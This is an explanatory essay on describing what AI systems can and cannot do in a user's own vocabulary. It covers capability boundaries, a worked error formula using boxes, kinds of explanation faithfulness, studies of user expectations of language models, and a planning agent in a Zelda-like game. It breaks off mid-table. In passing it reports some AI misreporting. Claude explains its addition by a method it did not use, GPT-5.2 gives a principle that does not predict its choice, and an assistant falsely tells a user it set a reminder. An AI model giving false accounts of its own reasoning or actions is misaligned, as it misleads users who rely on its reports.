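# Explaining what an AI system can and cannot do in each user's own vocabulary

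## The gap between a user's concepts and a machine's abilities

The limits of an AI system's abilities often depend on distinctions that its users do not make. A household robot might be able to pick up only boxes below a certain weight, while the family that owns it sorts boxes by size or by the room they belong in. Researchers in automated planning (the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal), robotics and machine learning have tried to describe such systems in terms that a particular user already knows, or to teach the user the missing terms.

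Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, call this difficulty a vocabulary mismatch and argue that a system should explain its decisions in the user's own vocabulary, whatever it computes with internally. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the same mismatch but think nearly the opposite, that people will have to coin and learn new words. Both groups want explanations that a person can use, and the hard part is keeping those explanations true to the system. How far that is possible depends on how well the user's concepts match the machine's behaviour, and a few definitions make the question precise enough for calculation.

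### What a machine can do, and where it stops

A robot's basic actions are the choices open to it at each moment, such as turning the wrist five degrees, closing the gripper or rolling forward ten centimetres. In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) distinguish these actions from **capabilities**, which are results the system can bring about by its own planning or learned behaviour, such as clearing the table. A software update can change a machine's capabilities while its actions stay the same, so an owner learns little from a list of motor commands about whether the robot can put the plates in the dishwasher.

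A **capability boundary** is the line between the situations in which the system achieves a given result and those in which it does not. For the table-clearing robot, it might run between dry plates and wet ones. Users learn rather little about these boundaries from ordinary AI evaluations. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, observe that evaluators seldom spell out what they mean by capability, and that nearly all of them average correctness over a set of questions, as though every question were equally informative. They regard a benchmark score as an inference that needs a theory behind it, not a direct measurement. A user who knows only that the robot clears 64 tables out of 100 still needs to know the boundary to decide whether to leave it alone with wet dishes.

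The **user's vocabulary** is the set of concepts that a particular person can use to sort situations and follow explanations. One member of the household may sort dishes into plates, glasses and pans, while another also has a concept of delicate things. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) idealise a user as a set of symbols, a way of giving each symbol a value, and a limited capacity for computation. In their example, somebody judges an object round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, and so "small and round" to degree 0.27. A person who knows the word "torque" but can't tell which of two jars needs more of it has the symbol but no way of giving it a value, and so lacks the concept for the purpose of sorting jars.

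**Vocabulary mismatch** occurs when a system's behaviour depends on distinctions that the user's vocabulary lacks or draws in a different place. If a robot drops wet plates and its owner has never had a reason to tell wet plates from dry ones, the owner's vocabulary lacks a distinction. If the owner and the robot both sort by "fragile", but the robot's detector fires on anything transparent, including plastic tumblers, they draw the distinction in different places. The second case is more likely to mislead the owner because the shared word hides the difference. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a neural network whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well. They would give the machine's concept its own label because it probably overlaps only partly with what people mean by sentiment.

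To compare a machine's states with a person's concepts, researchers need an **abstraction function**, a rule that turns a detailed machine state into the list of user concepts true in it. The household robot's state might hold camera pixels, joint angles and gripper pressure, and the function would return "mug on table, gripper empty, dishwasher open". Many detailed states produce the same list. Verma and colleagues give every concept a true-or-false test on the machine state. In their example of stacked blocks, block a counts as on block b if a is higher and their horizontal coordinates match. They acknowledge that such vocabularies can be inaccurate, and this test also passes when a third block sits between the two. When nobody can write the test by hand, researchers train a concept classifier to detect the concept.

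A capability boundary is **expressible** in a vocabulary if it can be stated exactly using the concepts in that vocabulary. In terms of the abstraction function f, this means that whenever two machine states s and t have f(s) = f(t), the robot either succeeds in both or fails in both. If the robot drops wet plates and nothing else, the boundary is expressible for an owner who has both "wet" and "plate". For an owner who has only "plate", a wet plate and a dry one yield the same list, so no sentence that uses only this owner's concepts can separate them. Barbiero and colleagues build and train models to follow a closely related design rule, that fixing the concepts should fix the model's output. A system built without that rule may or may not satisfy it.

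### Preconditions and effects

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) presented a problem-solving program from the Stanford Research Institute and gave planning researchers a compact way to write down what an action does. Later planners mostly use descendants of its notation, chiefly the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) from 1998. In this notation, a state of the world is a set of facts that hold. An action has preconditions, which determine whether the machine can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

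Take "pick up the mug". Its positive preconditions are "mug on table" and "gripper empty". It may have a negative one too, a fact that must not hold, say "mug is hot". Its effects add "holding mug" and delete "mug on table" and "gripper empty". *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rule for the next state in one line, which

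s′ = (s − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

expresses in plainer notation.

That paper's rule first removes the facts that the action makes false, then adds the facts that it makes true. Picking up the mug changes {mug on table, gripper empty, dishwasher open} to {holding mug, dishwasher open}. Facts that the effects don't mention stay the same. Plain STRIPS gives an action the same effects every time, which is often too simple. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) uses a richer form whose effects can depend on the circumstances (lifting a full mug quickly also wets the floor) and can affect objects that the action does not name (lifting a tray moves every glass on it).

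Verma and colleagues borrow the notation to describe whole capabilities, with the preconditions and effects written in the user's concepts. A **capability description** is a statement of when a capability works and what follows from using it, with probabilities where the outcome varies. Verma and colleagues leave out probabilities because they assume that an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Their descriptions translate naturally into sentences such as "if the table has only dry plates on it, the robot can reach a state in which the table is clear". Sreedharan and colleagues cite evidence that models of this form agree with folk psychology, the everyday way people make sense of what others do.

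Nobody can list all of an action's preconditions, which is a known weakness of describing actions this way. In John McCarthy's example, crossing a river by rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can think of a further requirement. Using the user's vocabulary makes the problem worse, because the user may have no concept for a missing condition. The description must then be wrong some of the time, and it is possible to work out how often.

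### A hundred boxes

In this invented example, a robot lifts every box below some weight limit and no box above it. A garage holds 100 boxes, 60 small and 40 big. The robot lifts 54 of the small ones and 10 of the big ones. Half of the boxes are red and half are blue, and it lifts 32 of each colour. Three people each want a yes-or-no rule for whether the robot can lift a given box, and each sorts boxes by one concept.

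| User sorts by | Group | Boxes | Robot lifts | Best answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | small | 60 | 54 | yes | 6 |
| Size | big | 40 | 10 | no | 10 |
| Colour | red | 50 | 32 | yes | 18 |
| Colour | blue | 50 | 32 | yes | 18 |
| Weight | below the limit | 64 | 64 | yes | 0 |
| Weight | above the limit | 36 | 0 | no | 0 |

The best rule gets 16 boxes wrong for the person who sorts by size, 36 for the person who sorts by colour, and none for the person who sorts by weight. Colour doesn't help here, because someone with no concepts who answers yes to every box also gets 36 wrong.

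The general formula takes only a few steps. A vocabulary divides situations into groups, and a yes-or-no description has to give one answer for a whole group, since the user cannot tell its members apart. Let P(g) be the share of situations that fall in group g, and p(g) the robot's success rate there. Answering yes is wrong for a fraction 1 − p(g) of the group, and answering no is wrong for a fraction p(g). The better answer therefore errs on the smaller of the two. The choice in one group does not affect any other, so the least possible error is the sum

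E = Σ P(g) × min(p(g), 1 − p(g)).

For size this gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.16, and for colour 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.36. Neither better wording nor a better algorithm for writing descriptions can get below E, because the vocabulary sets the limit. E is zero exactly when the success rate in every group that occurs is 0 or 1, which is the expressibility condition restricted to situations that occur.

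Adding a concept never raises E, because a user can ignore the extra concept and keep the old rule. To show this algebraically, suppose the new concept splits a group into two parts. Let a₁ and a₂ be the boxes the robot lifts in each part, and b₁ and b₂ the boxes it fails to lift, each as a share of all boxes. The group used to contribute min(a₁ + a₂, b₁ + b₂) to E, and it now contributes min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₂, b₂). Each new minimum is no larger than the corresponding term in either old sum, so the new total cannot exceed the smaller of those sums.

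The number of errors can stay the same, though, even when the user has learned something. Suppose the concept "rattles" splits the 60 small boxes in half, and the robot lifts all 30 that rattle and 24 of the 30 that do not. The best answer is still yes for both halves, so there are still 6 errors. It is useful to know that all 6 are among the boxes that do not rattle, but a yes-or-no rule cannot convey this.

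The least possible error also differs from the error a person will make in practice. Barbiero and colleagues note that no human can meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions, even if the rule is well formed. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, see a central tension between concise explanations and accurate ones. They report a finding by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo that people preferred explanations with one clause to conjunctions, even when the conjunction was more probable. So each new concept may lower E while increasing the user's actual mistakes. E also gives all mistakes equal weight, though a family with a box of china may consider some worse than others.

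One way to avoid the errors is to give a success rate instead of a yes or no. "The robot lifts nine in ten small boxes" is accurate, but it doesn't tell the user whether the robot will lift the small box by the door. That rate is high enough if a failed attempt does no harm, but it may be too low if the box holds china.

The statement also depends on which boxes are in the garage. Suppose the family repacks the small boxes with books, and the robot can now lift only 30 of the 60. "Nine in ten" is now false even though the robot hasn't changed, while the rule about weight is still true. Adding more small boxes would not matter if the mix of weights among them stayed the same. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) makes this point generally, arguing that an explanation is faithful relative to a distribution of data. Weld and Bansal describe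 a similar medical case, in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk, probably because patients with asthma received prompt and aggressive treatment. Asthma stood in for treatment, much as size stands in for weight in the garage. The model was highly accurate on its test data, but it would likely have badly underestimated the danger to an untreated patient with asthma.

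### Faithful in what sense

"The robot lifts small boxes" is correct for 84 boxes in 100, but size plays no part in what the robot does. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on which kind of faithfulness is meant. **Behavioural faithfulness** is how well an explanation predicts what the system will do, and **process faithfulness** is how well it describes the computation that produced the behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make this distinction for neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they call the second property "explanatory faithfulness". An explanation has this property to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's intermediate activations, which are the numbers each layer computes on the way to an output, so matching the outputs alone is not enough.

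**Understandability**, a further, separate property, is how well a given person can use the explanation to answer questions or make decisions. The test is how well the person performs a task, not whether they like the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but untrue account of the model's reasoning.

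An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two:

- *Behavioural faithfulness alone.* Somebody trains a second neural network to copy the robot's record of lifts and failures. It predicts all 100 boxes correctly by a computation of its own, and the owner cannot read it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) builds its argument on a pair like this, two models that compute the same map from inputs to outputs through different internal structure.
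- *Process faithfulness alone.* A technician prints the true values in one layer of the robot's control network during one lift. The printout reports a real part of the computation, but it omits the weight limit, so it does not predict the next lift, and it means nothing to the owner.
- *Understandability alone.* A neighbour explains that the robot lifts red boxes and leaves blue ones. Anyone can apply this without a slip. It errs on 18 red boxes and 32 blue ones, which is as good as tossing a coin, and colour has no role in the computation.

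The printout works as an example only because it is partial. Gauderis and colleagues point out that if an explanation is detailed enough to reconstruct every component of a model, the model's behaviour follows from combining them. In practice, researchers have only partial accounts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method for following computations inside Claude, the company's language model. Even on short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and understanding the result for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

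The same work contains a real example of an explanation with only two of the three properties. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. But the researchers found that one path inside the model estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Claude's explanation is easy to follow and leads to the right answer, but it doesn't describe the process the model used. The difference is harmless for ordinary sums. It would presumably matter when the rough estimate is wrong, since a user can't tell from the school method where that might happen.

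Measuring these properties separately is harder than defining them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against treating users' performance as evidence of faithfulness. They also find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The copied robot is a counterexample. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still describes the available measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly.

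Behavioural faithfulness is the easier of the two to test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 language models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted what each one would answer when a detail or two of the case changed, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the rise in accuracy divided by the largest rise possible, so a rise from 70 to 79 per cent would score 0.3. The explanations helped for every model, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37, but between 5 and 15 per cent of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were exchanged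 it chose to swerve, so anyone who relied on this easily understood principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

### Old words or new ones

The least possible error depends on which groups a vocabulary distinguishes, so one can either describe the system as well as possible in the user's existing words and accept the remaining error, or give the user new words. Verma and colleagues mention both options when they write that existing methods can "either elicit or impart a vocabulary". Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, treat both as parts of one process, vocabulary reconciliation, which also includes correcting disagreements over what a shared concept covers.

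Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if people can describe any concept by combining old ones, which they grant may be possible. Long descriptions are clumsy to reason with, as anyone would find who had to manage without the word "house". The example of the boxes shows that the case for new words is stronger for some users than for others. Somebody who can sort only by size and colour may be unable to describe weight in those terms, however long the description. But most people already have a concept of weight, and the person sorting by colour in the garage may simply not have thought to apply it, in which case they need a question or a hint. Kambhampati and colleagues expect users often to have the missing concept already, since the list of concepts that a system starts with will usually cover only part of what its user knows. They reserve teaching for systems of superhuman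 ability, where the user's whole vocabulary may fall short, and suggest borrowing methods from tutoring software.

The learner must also be able to use a new word. Hewitt and colleagues say it should name something a person doesn't yet understand but could come to understand. "Over the limit" meets that condition for the robot's owner if there is a scale in the garage. Without one, the owner can repeat the rule correctly and still not know which boxes it covers.

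## What people expect a language model to be able to do

The robot's owner can watch it try every box in the garage, but nobody can watch a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer every question it could be asked. A user sees it answer a few and has to guess the rest of its capability boundary from those.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, represent people's guesses about a model's abilities as a **human generalization function**. It takes one question, the model's answer to it, and a second question, and returns the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will get the second question right. People make the same kind of inference about each other. Somebody who can do college physics can presumably do long division, but we can't infer from that whether they have read any Japanese literature.

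Because these inferences decide what people use a model for, a more capable model can perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Someone who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may give it all their maths, and it will fail on the single-variable questions. The first model's user soon learns to give it only arithmetic, which it gets right.

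### From one answer to the next

Vafa and colleagues surveyed people to find out which inferences they make about language models. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections: Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles chosen to be difficult for language models.

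Most randomly chosen pairs of questions had no effect on people's estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick out pairs likely to change someone's estimate, and retrained it as more responses came in. By the end, given one pair that had changed estimates and one that had not, it ranked them correctly 81 per cent of the time. A rule based only on whether the model's earlier answer was right did so 60 per cent of the time, and GPT-4, prompted with ten examples, did so 64 per cent of the time.

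Wrong answers affected people's beliefs about a model more than right ones did. The average chance of a changed belief, as predicted by BERT, was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour made people doubt that the model could do complex chemistry, while a right answer made little difference. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two other experiments with a similar result, in which people thought a model was less accurate if its mistakes were on easy tasks.

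*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. But models don't always find the same things hard as people do. Llama-2 70B, one of the models Vafa and colleagues tested, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. It also tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, but failed a nearly identical puzzle about the same players.

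The football case is harder to put into words. A user could learn to separate economics from arithmetic, but any ordinary concept would group the two football puzzles together, so most users have no words for a boundary between them. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) finds something similar in mathematics and programming, where a model's internal representation of difficulty differs systematically from human judgments.

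### How a stronger model could do worse

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models with people's expectations, as predicted by BERT. Let b be the believed probability that a model will answer a question correctly. The model scores b if it does and α(1 − b) if it does not, so a larger α penalises misplaced trust more. They divide the model's total score by the highest total possible given its right and wrong answers. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 describes a user who needs a belief of at least 50 per cent, and α = 99 describes one who needs at least 99 per cent.

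For the first kind of user, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst, 0.466. For the second kind, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, 0.392 to 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give users false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

That reversal is smaller than it sounds. When α is 99, right answers hardly affect the score, so it is close to the average doubt, 1 − b, about the questions the model got wrong. The predicted belief on those questions was therefore a little over 0.6 for both models, and perhaps a percentage point or two higher for GPT-4. Dividing by the highest possible total also cancels the advantage GPT-4 gains by making fewer mistakes. Someone who asked both models the same questions would presumably still get fewer wrong answers from GPT-4. I think the level of belief is more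 worrying than the reversal, since people expected both models to succeed on most of the questions the models failed.

All eight models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's inferences to change with experience. Later studies have examined related questions but have not repeated the comparison of weak and strong models, so they don't show whether the reversal still holds. In a laboratory experiment, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people project their own choices onto generative AI nearly as strongly as onto other people, and predict the AI's choices less accurately. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) casts some doubt on the idea that people's use of AI follows their beliefs about it. For five of its tasks, an average of 2.3 per cent of participants predicted that they would use AI, but when other participants did the tasks, between 21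 and 54 per cent used it.

### Expecting tools that are not there

Besides surveying people about their expectations, researchers can look in chat logs for requests that only make sense if the user assumes the model has a certain ability. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) began with 500 conversations about Python programming and later extended the study to 11,429. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when the public could use GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free through a website that recorded every conversation. The assistant on that website could only read and write text. It could not access the web, run code or remember earlier conversations.

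The researchers used language models to pick out conversations that might contain a misconception, then checked these by hand. They found 450 with at least one of eight kinds of misconception.

| What the request assumed | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can read web pages | Consult a linked page of documentation | 221 |
| It works as a calculator | Evaluate an integral | 85 |
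| It can run code | Run a program and test whether it works | 84 |
| It can produce pictures or sound | Draw a curve | 62 |
| It remembers earlier conversations | Repeat an instruction from a previous session | 8 |
| It can act on the user's computer | Copy code to the clipboard | 7 |
| It knows the latest software | Update a program to the newest version of a library | 6 |
| It obeys system commands | Type "clear" to reset the conversation | 5 |

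The 450 make up about 4 per cent of the conversations, which is a lower bound because the automatic screening will have missed some requests. But some of these users may have known the limits and been testing them, so O'Brien and colleagues refer to potential misconceptions.

These users had no way of telling whether this particular assistant could read a web page. Vocabulary was probably not the problem, since anyone who pastes a link knows what reading a web page means. What an assistant can do also depends on how a company has set up the model. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a tool for running Python in 2023, at first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default, so the same request could work in one chat window but not in another.

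Many assistants can now browse and run code, so the list is dated, but newer tools bring new misconceptions. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software what to leave out. If the belief is wrong, the programmer may send sensitive data to an outside company.

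The assistant's replies often did little to help users learn what it could not do. Only 31 per cent of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal. The rate was 63 per cent when users wanted pictures or sound and 25 per cent when they wanted the assistant to read a web page. A text-only system can write a plausible summary of a page it has never opened far more easily than it can fake a picture. The assistant also told one user that it had set a reminder for a phone call.

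O'Brien and colleagues used internet addresses as a rough stand-in for individual users to see who repeated a misconception. Of the 144 addresses with a request to read the web, 26 had such requests in more than one conversation. None of the 62 addresses with a request for pictures or sound had such requests in more than one conversation. Perhaps people learn from a failure they can see, but the researchers point out that people whose requests visibly failed may instead have given up on the assistant and so disappeared from the logs.

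### Teaching people where a model is weak

If users can't discover through conversation what an AI can and cannot do, someone could teach them first. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a system that writes the lessons automatically. It starts from records of people doing a task alone and with an AI's help. The researchers can tell from these records, for each example, whether the person or the AI was right, and whether the person tended to rely on the AI.

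The system then converts every example into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar examples lie close together, and searches for regions where people rely on the AI too much or too little. A region has to be large enough to be worth a lesson, and the same advice should apply to most of its examples. A language model describes the region after reading 15 examples from inside it and five from outside.

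The first description is often too loose, so the system looks for cases outside the region that resemble the description and cases inside it that do not. The language model uses these counterexamples to revise the description. For example, one region contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the lack of traffic, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The model added the lack of traffic after it was given counterexamples from busy city streets.

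In each lesson, a participant tries an example, learns whether they and the AI were right, and then reads a description of the region and advice to use or ignore the AI there. Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks, finding traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image detector and answering MMLU questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw the advice on screen as they worked. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

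| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with advice on screen | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Person with AI, advice on screen only | 81.4 | 69.8 |

The lessons raised accuracy on the traffic-light task, which used an image detector, by 5.4 points, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). They made no detectable difference on the exam questions, which used a language model. Accuracy on those questions fell by about five points when people got on-screen advice without lessons. Mozannar and colleagues call this fall weakly significant, but its corrected p-value of 0.101 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

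Even the success is hard to attribute to the wording of the rules. Another group practised on examples from regions found by a rival method, with feedback but no descriptions, and scored 80.4. With about 50 people in each group, the gap between 80.4 and 82.6 could easily be due to chance. The regions may also be rather poor. When the researchers planted known regions in the data and tested whether the system could recover them, its agreement with the true grouping was 0.02 for road images and 0.17 for exam questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

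Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people could already tell from GPT-3.5's short explanations when the model was uncertain. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated the null result in more detail. They first grouped questions under existing labels, such as exam subjects, and found that the model did have weak spots worth teaching. In the MMLU health questions, for example, two subjects accounted for 36.7 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors. Methods for finding such patterns automatically had mixed success, and the method from the original study did not recover them accurately.

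Stringham and colleagues also question using final accuracy as the test, because a person may correctly decide not to trust the model on a question and still not know the answer. When they instead measured how well people could anticipate the model's successes and failures, which is closer to the purpose of a capability description, teaching had a positive effect.

Their threshold for a weak spot shows why the two measures can give different results. They count a group as worth teaching if the model gets at least one question in three wrong. At exactly that rate, the model is still right two times in three, so the better yes-or-no prediction is that it will be right. Avoiding the model then makes sense only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good, or if the user can do better alone. People who worked alone on the exam questions were right only 53 per cent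 of the time, so many of them would have been less accurate if they had followed a warning to avoid the model.

Better models may have fewer failure patterns that users can be taught. On a set of school mathematics problems sorted by 49 curriculum standards, GPT-3.5 had five groups above the threshold, which together held 37.6 per cent of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which held 11.2 per cent of its errors. A user who learned to expect mistakes in that group would still have no warning of nearly nine-tenths of GPT-4o's mistakes.

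### Asking the model

A user could ask the model what it can do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not. The experiment did not let models reason before estimating, because they might have solved the task first.

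Explanations of individual answers may be more useful, since a person can apply the stated reason to the next question. In Mayne and colleagues' test of behavioural faithfulness, explanations raised observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Only a detail or two changed between questions, so for each answer the test covers only a small part of the boundary between what the model can and cannot do.

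The benefit varied by subject, from 6 per cent of the greatest possible rise for moral dilemmas to 43 per cent for diabetes. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 points on the same scale. This suggests the explanations carry some information about the model that an outsider could not work out from the answer alone.

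But the observers in that experiment were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test with 28 people, who tried to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without explanations and 63.4 per cent with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth acknowledge that the study was too small to detect small effects reliably, but a large improvement in people's predictions would probably have shown up.

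The participants' notes help explain the difference. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the next question. In other cases, people relied on a detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction after reading a persuasive explanation.

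Language models were poor substitutes for these readers. On a wider set of questions in the same study, explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions people also answered, a model's prediction matched a person's only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The gains Mayne and colleagues report may therefore be a poor guide to what a human reader would gain.

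### One description for everybody

None of these descriptions was fitted to an individual user. Vafa and colleagues modelled people in the aggregate, and say that the true function may differ from person to person. Mozannar and colleagues pooled the decisions of 25 people in the traffic-light task and gave every later participant lessons from the same regions. Stringham and colleagues took their known weak spots from exam subjects and curriculum standards, which are teachers' categories. The explanations in the two prediction tests did not vary by reader.

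In an earlier onboarding study by members of Mozannar's group, participants saw examples and then described in their own words where an AI was weak. Only half got this right, and that half performed significantly better on the task. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026) followed 36 graduate students who used Google's Gemini assistant for data analysis. When the students had ample time, technical experience predicted how well they did, but familiarity with AI did not. The experienced students wrote clearer requests and used the assistant to improve their plans, while novices mostly used it to fix immediate problems such as error messages.

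Mozannar and colleagues suggest that a system could learn a person's habits from a few of their decisions and choose lessons to fit them, but they did not try it. Their method already looks for places where people rely on the AI mistakenly, so it would need each person's own record instead of pooled records. A driver who already ignores the detector on dark highways could then skip that lesson and spend the time on city streets. The lesson would still need to describe city streets using distinctions this driver can make while driving.

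## Describing a game-playing agent in a player's words

Mozannar and colleagues had a language model choose the words for an AI's weak spots and then taught those words to everybody, whereas Verma and colleagues start with the user's words. Their algorithm takes a list of concepts the user already has and works out which of an agent's capabilities those concepts can describe, along with each one's preconditions and effects. An agent here is any program that chooses actions to reach a goal. Their main example is a small video game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*.

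The hero, Link, moves around a grid that contains walls, a key, a door and a monster called Ganon, which never leaves its cell. To win, Link has to defeat Ganon and pick up the key, in either order, and then go through the door. He loses if he walks into Ganon's cell.

### Why the keys are not enough

The agent plays by pressing five keyboard keys. W, A, S and D stand for up, left, down and right, and E does everything else. If Link is already facing up and the cell above is free, W moves him up one cell. If he is facing any other way, W only turns him to face up. E picks up the key in the game when Link is next to it, and defeats the monster Ganon when Link is next to it and facing it.

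A list of the agent's five keys, like a list of a robot's motor commands, doesn't show whether the agent can defeat Ganon, since a program that presses keys at random has the same five keys as one that wins every game. Individual key presses are also too fine-grained to reason with, because crossing the grid can take a dozen or more.

A player's vocabulary may not be enough to describe correctly what the control keys do. Verma and colleagues supply seven concepts for this game: whether an object is at a location, whether a location has a wall, whether a location is clear, whether Link has the key, whether he has escaped, whether Ganon is alive, and whether Link is next to Ganon, the key or the door. None of them covers which way Link is facing. Suppose Ganon is in the cell to Link's left. Pressing A walks Link into Ganon's cell and loses the game if he is already facing left, but only turns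 him if he is facing up. The seven concepts are the same in both cases, so no description of A in these words can be right both times.

"Defeat Ganon" doesn't have this problem, because the agent can turn Link towards the monster before pressing E. So a vocabulary can be precise enough to describe a capability but too coarse to describe the actions that make it up.

### Questions that separate two descriptions

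The algorithm relies on an earlier one, the agent interrogation algorithm from *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019). The earlier algorithm starts with a list of the agent's actions and a list of the user's concepts, then questions the agent to work out each action's preconditions and effects.

An action may require a given fact to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, and may then make the fact true, make it false, or leave it alone, which gives nine combinations. The researchers exclude two as redundant (requiring a fact to be true and then making it true, or requiring it to be false and then making it false), which leaves seven. With only two actions and five facts, there are ten such choices, and so 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, possible descriptions.

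The method therefore settles one blank at a time. It compares two candidate descriptions that differ only in that blank, searching for a test on which they predict different results. For example, a delivery robot might load packages onto a truck. One candidate requires the package to be where the truck is, and the other does not. The two predict different results if the robot is ordered to load a package while the truck is at the depot and the package is somewhere else. The robot carries out the order in a simulator, and the method discards the candidate whose prediction was wrong.

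An ordinary planning program can find such a test, because the search is a planning problem whose goal is any state where the two candidates disagree. Rejecting a candidate also rules out every fuller description that would have built on it, which means three descriptions with one more blank filled, nine with two more, and so on. The method needed 17 questions on a standard test problem called Gripper, which has 30 blanks, and 535 on another based on the card game Freecell, which has 2,000.

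Verma and colleagues prove that the method always stops and that the descriptions left at the end make the same predictions as the agent's true model. But the proof assumes the agent supplies a list of its actions and the user's concepts can express how those actions work. The Zelda agent can only supply its five keys, which the player's concepts cannot describe, so the later algorithm has to find something else to describe.

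### From a recording to a capability

The method first gives the agent random tasks in a simulator, each with a starting state and a goal, and records every state the agent passes through. Verma and colleagues show a short part of one recording, in which the agent presses S, A, E and A. Link starts in cell 6-3, with Ganon immediately to his left in cell 5-3.

| Key pressed | What happens on screen | The same state in the player's concepts |
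|---|---|---|
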